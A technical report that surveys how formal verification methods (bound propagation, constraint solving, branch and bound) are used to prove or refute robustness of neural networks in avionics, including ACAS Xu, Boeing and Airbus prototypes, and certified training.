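# Formal methods for improving the robustness of machine-learning models in avionics: applications and evidence

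## What does robustness mean for a learned model on an aircraft, and what can be proved about it?

Avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems for flight control, navigation, surveillance, communications and display. Programmers write conventional avionics software line by line, and each line can be traced to a written requirement. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts thousands or millions of numerical parameters until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, and nobody can trace a given parameter to a requirement. Most of the models that engineers propose for aircraft are neural networks, which are functions made of successive layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative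 ones with zero.

Formal methods are mathematical techniques that try to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. For a neural network on an aircraft, the property is often robustness, meaning that small or foreseeable changes to the input must not cause an unacceptable change in the output. A proof of robustness is evidence about the current network, and a failed proof can help engineers decide how to change it.

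### Learned functions and their inputs

Developers want machine learning for functions including vision-based navigation, obstacle sensing, speech-to-text, predictive maintenance and cockpit assistance, according to *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) adds camera-based landing guidance and the detection of runways and runway debris. Networks can also serve as surrogates, which replace slower engineering calculations.

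A training set covers only part of the variation in the inputs to these functions. Range measurements are noisy, a failed sensor can keep sending a plausible constant, fog or snow changes camera images, and an attacker may alter an input on purpose. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning divides these cases into two groups. Stability concerns small perturbations such as sensor noise. Robustness in adverse conditions concerns edge and corner cases, inputs unlike the training data, and "adversarial" inputs, which someone has searched for because they make the model err. Both are defined relative to the operational design domain, the conditions and input ranges within which the learned component is meant to work. Below, "robustness" covers both groups.

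The importance of deliberate manipulation is debatable. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) think it unlikely that anyone could tamper with image formation on the scale of an airport. They still count local instability, where a small input change produces a large output change, as a major failure mode of learned models, because small variations also occur in ordinary operation.

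### Definitions

Write f for the network, x₀ for a given input and ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ for the largest change in any single input variable. A classifier computes one score per class and selects the class with the best score; call that class c(x). The classifier is locally robust at x₀ within the distance δ if

c(x′) = c(x₀) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ.

The inputs x′ fill a box around x₀, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Flight data come in different units, such as feet, radians and seconds, so developers either rescale the inputs first or give each variable its own δ.

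A regression model returns a number, for example a braking distance. Here some change of the output is normal, and the definition needs a second tolerance ε:

|f(x′) − f(x₀)| ≤ ε for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ.

EASA defines the stability of a trained model almost identically, as ‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε, except that both x and x′ range over the whole input set. Every ReLU network satisfies this formula for any ε if δ is small enough, because it has some constant L with ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖, so δ = ε/L works. The formula becomes a real requirement once someone fixes both numbers, for example δ from the sensor's error and ε from what the aircraft can tolerate.

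A classifier that gives more than one output cannot be locally robust everywhere. A collision-avoidance system has to switch from "turn left" to "turn right" somewhere, and inputs next to the switch are never robust, however good the network is. Robustness claims about classifiers therefore concern chosen inputs or regions. They also don't establish correctness, since a network that returned "turn left" for every input would be robust everywhere but wrong whenever the aircraft should turn right.

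Monotonicity is a requirement about direction. Suppose that f estimates the remaining life of a bearing and that input i measures its wear. More wear must not lengthen the estimate:

x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, with all other inputs equal, ⇒ f(x′) ≤ f(x).

Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, has contributed networks with requirements of this kind to an annual contest for verifiers, the programs that apply formal methods to trained networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the three convolutional networks, which estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from 400 to 800 sensor readings over a window of time. The robustness requirements cover changes of 5 to 40 per cent in between 2 and 16 of these readings. The monotonicity requirements cover shifts of 5 to 20 per cent in the readings from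 a given point.

The same benchmark contains if-then requirements of the general form x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, meaning that whenever the inputs lie in region X, the output must lie in the permitted set Y. Local robustness is the special case in which X is a small box around one example x₀. Requirements on large regions are closer to what an aircraft engineer would write down, but they are usually harder to prove.

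Region X is harder to define for camera images. Durand and colleagues point out that a box around an image, with a small tolerance on every pixel, describes pixel noise well but changes in brightness or scale badly. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, avoids this problem by placing a second network in front of the controller. This network generates the camera image from four numbers: the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. A region of those numbers therefore has a physical meaning. However, the proof covers only the images that the network can generate, and it does not establish that real images resemble them.

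### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu recurs throughout this research. It belongs to the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems and is designed for uncrewed aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes its horizontal logic and the attempt to replace that logic with neural networks.

Seven variables describe an encounter between the aircraft that carries the system, the ownship, and another aircraft, the intruder:

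- ρ, the distance between them
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the speed of the ownship
- the speed of the intruder
- τ, the time until the two lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

An advisory is the manoeuvre instruction the system issues. The five advisories are clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turns of 3 degrees per second).

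The designers computed the best choice in advance. They treated the encounter as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, solved it by dynamic programming, and stored a score for each advisory at each point of a grid over the seven variables. The grid has 120 million points, so the table holds 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 GB, even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180. According to Julian and colleagues, a size under 120 MB would suit legacy avionics. Memory is still limited on newer hardware, as Christensen and colleagues give 512 MB for the latest variants of one flight management computer. Networks are one way to reduce the storage needed. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes another, which is to store the tables as decision diagrams, a compact graph form.

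The first network that Julian and colleagues trained needed 2.4 MB. Its advisory differed from the table's at 2.02 per cent of the grid points (about 2.4 million) and took fifty times as long to compute. To recover the speed, they divided the table by the five previous advisories and nine values of τ, and trained a small network on each of the 45 parts. Each network takes the five remaining variables as input. All 45 together occupy about 3 MB, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

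The 45 networks exist in more than one version. Those in the 2018 study have six hidden layers of 45 neurons each, while those in the verification benchmark have six layers of 50. The scoring conventions also differ. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the lowest score marks the best advisory in the benchmark, whereas Julian and colleagues select the advisory with the highest score. The meaning of a requirement on a score therefore depends on which convention applies.

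In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the final set of networks did about as well as the table. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. The system was more likely to reverse its advice with the networks, with a probability of 0.0314 compared with 0.0270 for the table. Julian and colleagues did not take these results as a guarantee, because simulation checks millions of states and a continuous input space has infinitely many. They named formal methods as the way to determine, for instance, whether the system always alerts when an intruder is near.

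Verification researchers have since worked with ten such requirements. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 separate proof tasks. Many studies instead use HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source horizontal and vertical systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. Christensen and colleagues report that the full systems' tables are up to four orders of magnitude larger. A result on HCAS does not carry over to ACAS Xu without further work.

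### How a verifier reaches an answer

A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (a concrete input on which the network breaks the requirement) or no answer. It is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, treat soundness as a condition that every formal method must meet, and completeness as something that tools often give up for speed and automation. No algorithm can decide correctness for all programs, so a sound, automatic verifier for programs in general must be incomplete. ReLU networks without loops are simpler, and complete methods exist for them. However, Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, a result that *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites against formal verification, and every known exact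 method can need time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Constraint solving is the most direct approach. The verifier writes the network as a system of equations, adds the negation of the requirement and searches for a solution. A solution is a counterexample; if none exists, the requirement holds. Each ReLU is either inactive, with z ≤ 0 and output 0, or active, with z ≥ 0 and output z. Once a case is fixed for every ReLU, the problem is linear and easy to solve. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, so a solver's speed depends on discarding most of them without examining them. Reluplex, the solver that first proved the ACAS Xu requirements, works this way. Mixed-integer programming encodes the same cases with variables that can only be 0 or 1.

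Bound propagation avoids splitting the problem into cases. The verifier starts with the limits on the inputs and computes, layer by layer, limits on every neuron's value. If the limits on the output satisfy the requirement, the proof is complete. The method is fast and sound, but the computed limits can be too wide to prove a requirement that the network meets.

Interval bounds can fail to prove a requirement that is true, as a network with two neurons shows. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and require the output to be at most 1.5. The function equals |x|, so its output lies between 0 and 1 and meets the requirement. Interval analysis bounds each neuron separately. Each receives a number between −1 and 1 and returns one between 0 and 1, so the computed bounds on the sum are 0 and 2. Because 2 exceeds 1.5, the requirement can't be proved this way. An output of 2 would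 need x = 1 in the first neuron and x = −1 in the second, which the interval calculation allows because it doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same x.

Better bounds take that fact into account. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this limit to both neurons gives f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. The x terms cancel, the upper limit is exact and the proof succeeds. Linear bound propagation does this for whole networks, using straight-line limits instead of numbers. On larger networks the lines cannot all fit tightly, so the bounds are no longer exact.

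Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first computes bounds. If they are inconclusive, it splits the problem, either by cutting the input region (in the example, a cut at zero would be enough) or by fixing one ReLU as active or inactive, and computes tighter bounds for each part. Once every ReLU in a part is fixed, the network is linear on that part, so the procedure is complete for ReLU networks given enough time.

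The best tools in the 2026 competition work this way and compute the bounds on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately plain entry called SuperSimple, which searched for counterexamples and then propagated bounds without splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. It ran on a machine without a graphics processor, so the gap is not all due to the method. Still, counterexamples are easy to find, and most of the extra work goes into proofs.

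These results make some of the older scepticism out of date. Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal verifiers were slow and confined to small feed-forward ReLU networks, and *Bounding the Black Box* puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. The 2026 tasks include image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and small vision transformers. However, the proofs for large image networks typically concern tiny changes to each pixel, around one image at a time, and EASA describes formal methods as promising but so far limited to local evaluations. Durand and colleagues prefer a statistical verifier, which works on any model but only estimates the probability of failure, by sampling the operating conditions, and doesn't prove a result.

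A sound algorithm can also be implemented incorrectly. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from one established tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and one such result from the competition's winner. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs in finite precision. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. The competition's organisers list proofs that a second program can check as a longer-term goal.

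### Measuring robustness and improving it

Proving that a network is robust does not change the network, so Vidot and colleagues divide the literature on robustness into work that verifies it and work that enhances it. The two are combined when developers use a verifier's output to improve the model. In the simplest version, which EASA outlines, a solver searches for inputs that cause the model to fail, and developers add them to the training data and retrain the model. This may help, but it does not guarantee that the next search will find no such inputs.

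Other approaches use formal methods more directly. Certified training teaches the network to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case error. Repair changes the parameters of a trained network so that it satisfies a requirement it violated. Developers can also choose a structure that makes a violation impossible, for example by excluding negative weights where the output must rise with an input. Input-space partitioning divides the possible inputs into regions and analyses or handles each one separately. A safety net uses a stored table to override the network on inputs where it errs or where no proof succeeded.

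The natural measure of success is the verified fraction, the share of tested inputs or regions for which the verifier proved the property. It depends on the verifier as well as the network. In the two-neuron example, it rises from 0 to 100 per cent for the same network when linear bounds replace intervals. A fair comparison therefore tests the same component before and after the change, using the same requirements, verifier and time limit.

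Figures for image classifiers in the report by Ladner and colleagues show how easily the comparison goes wrong. Kaulen trained two networks by the same certified method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with a tolerance of 2/255 per pixel:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

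Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved it robust. The wider network looks more accurate, but its certified accuracy is 5.8 percentage points lower. Its share of undecided cases is also 7.8 points higher, so it may be just as robust but harder to verify.

Studies should report ordinary accuracy alongside the verified fraction because robustness alone is easy to achieve, as the constant "turn left" network shows. They should also report a third measure, computing requirements, which covers training time, memory and time per decision. The first ACAS Xu network would have passed on accuracy and memory but failed because of its fiftyfold increase in running time. A study that reports only one of the three measures, or that compares two different components, supports a weaker conclusion about improvement.

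The kind of component the researchers changed also matters. A research prototype is a network built to study a method, often on public or simplified data. HCAS and VCAS are research prototypes, and so in practice are the ACAS Xu benchmark networks. NASA's 2014 flight test of ACAS Xu came before these networks, so it is not evidence about them. An industrial prototype comes from a manufacturer or supplier that has a product in mind, as with the remaining-life networks from Collins Aerospace. A component in service has been approved and flies on aircraft. In 2018 Julian and colleagues called neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics unprecedented, and in 2026 Christensen and colleagues still described safety-critical learned systems as future ones. Formal methods are already used on conventional code. Urban and Miné report that the aircraft industry uses a sound analyser, Astrée,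 to rule out run-time errors in C programs of up to a few million lines, with very few false alarms.

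## What weaknesses have proofs and counterexamples shown in aircraft networks?

Researchers have used verifiers on aircraft networks mainly to find out how robust the existing versions are. In networks for collision avoidance, maintenance and camera-based object recognition, they proved some requirements and found counterexamples to others. All of these networks are prototypes. Most of the published figures concern six components of very different sizes:

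| Component | Inputs | Neurons | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories, 45 networks | 5 | 300 in each | Reluplex |
| Landing collision predictor, Boeing | 8 | 256 | Venus |
| Collision-avoidance planner, Boeing | 8 | 128 | Marabou |
| Stress surrogate, Airbus | 216 | 330 | CROWN and a mixed-integer solver |
| Runway object classifier, Airbus | 1,024 (32 × 32 grey pixels) | about 8,000 | Marabou |
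| Obstacle classifier, Boeing | 195,075 (255 × 255 colour pixels) | about 100,000 | Venus |

### Collision avoidance

The earliest of these results concern ACAS Xu. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) adapted the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities, to networks with ReLUs. Their solver represents each ReLU by two variables, its value before and after the function, and lets these be temporarily inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits the problem into the active and the inactive case only after correcting the same ReLU five times. Once it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the limits it had computed often determined which case applied to all the others, so it examined only a tiny part of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered each in 93 seconds or less,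 while the best general-purpose solver answered only three.

Katz and colleagues then checked ten requirements on the networks, divided into 171 tasks. Reluplex proved that the requirement held in 130 tasks, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on 5. The settled tasks took about ten days of computing, and the longest proof took 50 hours. The proofs establish that 42 of the networks never issue "clear of conflict" in two sets of situations with the intruder directly ahead.

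Nearly all the counterexamples came from one requirement, that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Of the 36 networks checked, 35 violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may advise continuing the turn even if the intruder is far away. The requirement was at fault because it did not account for the previous advisory.

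The remaining counterexample exposed an error in a network. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should issue either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input on which the network issued neither and did not match the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. Katz and colleagues said retraining would correct it, but they gave no figures for a retrained network.

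Katz and colleagues also measured local robustness, though only for one network and five arbitrary inputs. At two of the inputs, the advisory was provably constant within a distance of δ = 0.025 but changed within δ = 0.05. At the other three, it stayed constant up to 0.1, the largest distance tried. Proof time rose steeply with distance, for one input from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to four hours at δ = 0.1. A stronger property covers every pair of nearby inputs, as in EASA's definition of stability. To prove it, the solver must analyze two copies of the network at once, and Katz and colleagues succeeded only for small networks. The solver also computes with rounded numbers, so its proofs could be wrong, although it monitors the accumulated error to make this unlikely.

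*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) analysed Boeing's landing collision predictor with Venus, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. The network is meant for airports without a control tower. It estimates the probability of a collision from the position, heading and speed of the landing aircraft and of a vehicle on the ground, and the aircraft abandons the landing if this probability exceeds 0.75. Boeing trained the network in a simple two-dimensional simulation, with a Cessna 208 as the aircraft. The network has almost as many neurons as one ACAS Xu network, but Venus answered the queries about it in less than a second.

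The last step of the network is a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability. The verifier, Venus, does not support this function, but it can check z instead. The sigmoid always rises with z, so the probability reaches 0.75 exactly when z reaches ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Kouvaros and colleagues took 100 simulated states that the network had classified correctly, 50 that led to a collision and 50 that did not. For the safe states, Venus proved that no change up to ε = 1.5 would make the aircraft abandon the landing. For the collision states, it proved that the warning would persist in 48 cases up to ε = 0.5, in 47 up to ε = 1 and in 45 up to ε = 1.5.

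It is unclear whether the failures are errors. As Kouvaros and colleagues suggest, a vehicle that is a little further away or slower may no longer be on course for a collision, in which case withdrawing the warning is correct. They apply the same ε to positions, headings and speeds without giving units, so the radii cannot be compared with the accuracy of a real sensor. When they varied one input at a time by up to 1, changes in the vehicle's speed removed the warning in three of 50 cases, and changes in each of the other inputs removed it in one. A difference of two cases is too small to rank the sensors by importance.

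Boeing's collision-avoidance planner had more serious weaknesses, although engineers had already tested it in flight with two light aircraft. Boeing trained the network by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The simulator penalised it when the two aircraft came within 2,000 metres of each other and rewarded it for returning to the original route. The network outputs a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second to the left or right. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023), in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to check whether the network keeps the required distance.

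Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so Liu and colleagues first had to turn the distance requirement into a linear condition on the turn rate. They considered the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart. If both fly at speed v, the distance d between them changes at the rate

ḋ = v (cos α − cos φ), with α = β − ψ and φ = β − ω.

Here β is the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's nose, ψ is the intruder's heading minus the ownship's, and ω is the angle through which the ownship turns in the next second, with right turns positive. Between 0 and 180 degrees the cosine falls as the angle grows, so the distance shrinks when α > φ, which means ω > ψ. So with the intruder on the right, the ownship must not turn right by more than the difference in headings. The network can turn the ownship by at most 3 degrees in a second, so its choice matters only when ψ lies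 between −3 and 3 degrees, and within that range a safe turn always exists.

Liu and colleagues sampled intruder directions between 0 and 180 degrees, and for each one Marabou found a state in which the network chose an unsafe turn. Unsafe here means only that the distance between the aircraft starts to fall below 2,000 metres, not that they collide. The analysis did not check whether the aircraft would ever reach such a state. Liu and colleagues think the simulator rarely produced these boundary states during training, so the network had little opportunity to learn from them.

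The network also failed in five of the six typical encounters specified, such as a head-on approach or an intruder overtaking from behind. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports a proof that the ownship always turned away when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, and a counterexample showing that it did not always turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. In a robustness test at five inputs, changing the scaled input variables by 0.02 was enough at one input to turn a strong left turn into a right turn. Sensor noise of that size could make the aircraft swing from side to side. In the flight demonstration that Cofer describes, a monitor could replace the network's plan with one from a backup planner.

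### Maintenance

Maintenance networks have many more inputs than the collision-avoidance networks, but those inputs still have a physical meaning. Airbus developed its surrogate to predict the stress in parts of an aircraft structure from the loads on it. Maintenance programmes often assume that all aircraft in a fleet have had similar, rather heavy use. An airline that knew each aircraft's actual stress history could avoid unnecessary maintenance, but the engineering simulation that computes the stress is too slow for routine use.

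Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, tested whether small changes in the loads cause only small changes in the predicted stress. The network has 216 inputs and 81 outputs. In the requirement, x is a test point and x′ any input in which each load differs from its value in x by at most 5 per cent. For every output fᵢ,

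|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10,

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05 · |fᵢ(x)| if |fᵢ(x)| > 10.

A test point counts as stable only if all 81 outputs stay within these limits. Before Airbus used formal methods, its engineers sampled random inputs near each point. This was slow and covered only part of the region.

Ducoffe and colleagues replaced the sampling with three steps. An adversarial attack, a search that follows the slope of the network's output, looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, the bound-propagation method CROWN tries to prove that the point is stable. A complete mixed-integer solver settles the points that are still open. The table gives the results for 1,000 test points and two versions of the network, which differ in the number of epochs, or passes through the training data:

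| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample found by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Stability proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Stability proved by the complete solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time for the three steps | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the complete solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

About 44 to 45 per cent of the points were unstable, and the attack found all of them. Formal methods proved that the other points are stable, which no attack can do. The longer training did not improve the network's stability and made it harder to verify, with CROWN leaving 23 points undecided instead of 4.

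How serious the instability is depends on the requirement. Almost all the failures occurred at stresses above 10, the point at which the permitted change drops abruptly from 1 to about 0.5. Even a perfectly accurate surrogate could fail the test where loads partly cancel each other. For example, if the true stress is load A minus load B, with A = 200 and B = 160, the stress is 40 and the requirement allows a change of 2. If A rises by 5 per cent to 210 and B falls by 5 per cent to 152, the true stress rises to 58, so a network that stayed within the limit would be wrong. Ducoffe and colleagues want to examine looser limits, so the 45 per cent should not be read as an error rate.

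They also found that some of the 81 outputs were much easier to attack than others, and say that Airbus is using this result to strengthen the model. The tested versions are less mature than the ones Airbus intends to use. The next step is to include stability in the training objective, but the 2024 paper has no results for a network trained this way. In *Robustness Verification*, a presentation from November 2024, Ducoffe (2024) adds the requirement that surrogates be monotonic in some of their inputs.

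Monotonicity is already a requirement for the Collins Aerospace network that estimates the remaining life of bearings. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the agency's joint project with the company, the network's output is used for maintenance on the ground, so an error would not directly affect an aircraft in flight. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) set out to verify the network's stability and monotonicity in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*.

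Both requirements should hold for all inputs, but that is too hard to prove directly. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues instead check them in a region around each point of the test data. Abstract interpretation, which includes bound propagation, can prove that a region meets the requirement. If its bounds are too loose, they use simulation to search the region for a counterexample. If both methods fail, the region remains undecided. Airbus runs the search before the proof, which saves time when many points are unstable, because the search settles those points quickly.

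Kirov, Rollini and colleagues check only the neighbourhood of test points instead of all inputs. They leave for future work both the evidence that these points represent the whole input space well enough and a mathematical bound on the error. They report that their numerical results confirm that the approach is applicable. EASA agrees that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but considers that the tools need further development to handle high-dimensional models. EASA's summary mentions no improved version of the estimator. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) published trained models, test data and requirements, so other researchers can test changes to the estimator on the same tasks.

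### Camera images

Image networks are the hardest to verify, partly because of their size. Boeing's obstacle classifier, the second system that Kouvaros and colleagues analysed, distinguishes vehicles from people and reports anything else as a novel object. Boeing trained it without pictures of aeroplanes, then used such pictures to test whether it reports unfamiliar objects as novel. Its overall error rate on unchanged images was 30 per cent, so it was far from ready for use.

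Venus could not even write down the verification problem at first, because it ran out of memory or time. Kouvaros and colleagues solved this by using the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. They then tested 20 randomly chosen images that the network had classified correctly, with a limit of two hours per image:

| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
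|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The successful proofs took about 42 to 45 minutes each on average. The network is provably robust to the smallest change, 0.0001, but this change may be too small to matter. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary digital image has 256 levels of brightness per colour, so neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart. If Boeing used this scale, the change in the first row would be one fortieth of a step between levels, and the result would establish almost nothing about real pictures. A change of 0.001 would still be only a quarter of a step. The change in the last row would be two or three steps, which a person would hardly notice, yet half of the images failed. In the counterexample that Kouvaros and colleagues describe, the network classified a vehicle as a "novel object", so the system would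 still have reported an obstacle, but of the wrong type.

Tests of Airbus's runway object classifier were more informative because they included changes that occur in ordinary operation. The classifier's images come from a project that recorded video on 400 flights over two years. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Airbus cropped images of 224 × 224 pixels and reduced them to 32 × 32 for the network. The classifier labels each image as aircraft, vehicle, person or no object, and it labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3 per cent).

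Elboher and colleagues defined three kinds of change. Noise may change each pixel independently by up to ε. A brightness change adds the same number b, at most β in size, to every pixel. A contrast change moves every pixel value x towards or away from a fixed mean μ:

x′ = μ + c (x − μ), with c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

Marabou has no built-in way to represent changes in brightness or contrast, so an extra layer in front of the network applies them. For brightness, this layer has one extra neuron with the value b, and its connections add b to all pixels. Marabou then solves an ordinary verification problem in which b may vary. Contrast multiplies the pixel values, so the image itself must be built into the added layer, and each image needs its own version of the network.

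The team also reduced the number of verifier runs. If the network is robust to a given amount of noise and brightness change, it is robust to any smaller amount, and a counterexample at one amount also applies to any larger amount. On a grid with noise on one axis and brightness on the other, the robust combinations therefore lie below a stepped boundary, and the verifier only needs to test combinations along it. This saved 59 per cent of the runs for noise and brightness, and a binary search based on the same principle saved 62 per cent for contrast.

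The classifier proved far more sensitive to noise than to the other changes:

| Change | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ε = 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 1,097 |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 1,097 |
| Brightness, β = 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 1,097 |
| Brightness, β = 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 1,097 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 1,145 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 1,145 |
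| Contrast, γ = 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 1,145 |

In the rows for noise, many images have neither a proof nor a counterexample. A single run could take up to 6.25 hours, and the noise and brightness analysis excludes 48 of the 1,145 images because they took too long. Successful proofs for noise alone took 5 minutes on average at ε = 0.05 and 31 minutes at ε = 0.1. Counterexamples took less than a minute.

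Elboher and colleagues find the pattern somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce camera noise but cannot control the light at an airport. However, part of the pattern follows from the definitions. Noise lets the search choose 1,024 numbers freely, while brightness lets it choose only one. Noise of 0.05 also allows every brightness change of at most 0.05, so any network robust to the noise must be robust to the brightness change. The absolute figures are more useful. The network kept its answer for 87 per cent of the images under brightness changes of up to half the full scale, but Marabou could prove the same for only 21 per cent under noise of one twentieth.

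None of these changes represents fog, rain on the lens, a new viewing angle or a vehicle type absent from the training data. Developers can specify a pixel box exactly, but nobody has an equally exact description of all images that show a person on a runway. Cofer considers perception the hardest function to verify, both because its requirements are hard to state and because the networks are large. He suggests measuring training data by scenarios, such as the arrangement of objects in a generated scene, instead of by pixels.

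Both studies left cases undecided partly because of the limits of the tools available in 2021 and 2024. Repeating the studies with newer tools would probably decide more cases, since the 2026 competition for verifiers included image classifiers with millions of parameters. But the counterexamples already found would still be valid, and the missing requirements would still be missing. The small picture size is another limit, because a proof for 32 × 32 pixels does not apply to a network that reads the original image.

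### Design choices that can follow from the results

A proof or counterexample improves an aircraft network only if someone acts on it. Katz, Kouvaros, Liu, Ducoffe, Elboher and their colleagues all mention further training or more robust models as a next step, but none of the five papers reports that developers changed a network because of the findings and then verified it again. The closest comparison is between Airbus's five versions of the stress surrogate, which showed no gain from longer training. Elboher and colleagues say that analyses like theirs support the development of more robust classifiers at Airbus, but they give no figures.

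Developers can still use such results to choose between models with similar accuracy. They may also need to consider how hard each model is to verify, since longer training made the stress surrogate harder to verify. The choice of which function the network performs matters even more. Cofer recommends starting with networks that have a few numerical inputs with known minimum and maximum values, for which engineers may be able to demonstrate that no unintended behaviour exists. The running times support this recommendation, as Venus needed less than a second for the landing predictor with eight inputs but spent two hours on many of the camera images without reaching an answer.

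Counterexamples also show which training data are missing. Liu and colleagues propose starting some simulated encounters at the 2,000-metre boundary, where the planner failed and which earlier simulations had rarely reached. They also suggest working backwards from states where a violation is unavoidable to earlier states where a different turn would have prevented it. An engineer can usually name the correct action in these earlier states, so they can also serve as labelled examples.

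Third, developers can use verification results to set limits on the inputs. If the verifier proves that an advisory stays constant within δ of an input and the sensor's error is smaller than δ, noise cannot change the advisory at that input. If δ is smaller than the error, developers can require a better sensor, filter the signal or exclude the region from the operational design domain. For the runway classifier, Elboher and colleagues mention noise reduction and continuous monitoring of camera quality. Developers need clear units and a correct requirement before they set such a limit. The units of the landing predictor's ε were unclear, and the ACAS Xu requirement that 35 networks broke was incorrect.

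A limit derived from test points also applies only near those points. The network may behave differently between them, and adding test points narrows the gaps but doesn't close them. Collins Aerospace is also working on this problem. Its paper *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, by Clavière, presents a method that aims to bound a model's error on unseen inputs with a mathematical guarantee, whereas the usual statistical bounds hold only with a stated level of confidence.

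## Can a network be trained so that its robustness can be proved?

Small networks can be trained so that their robustness can be proved for small tolerances, usually with some loss of accuracy. Developers trained the aircraft networks described so far on examples or in simulation, and verification came afterwards. Certified training instead computes provable bounds on the network's outputs at every training step and adjusts the parameters to bring those bounds within the requirement. Researchers have used a form of this method to produce ACAS Xu networks that provably meet all their requirements, but there seems to be no published result for an industrial aircraft component.

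### The worst-case objective

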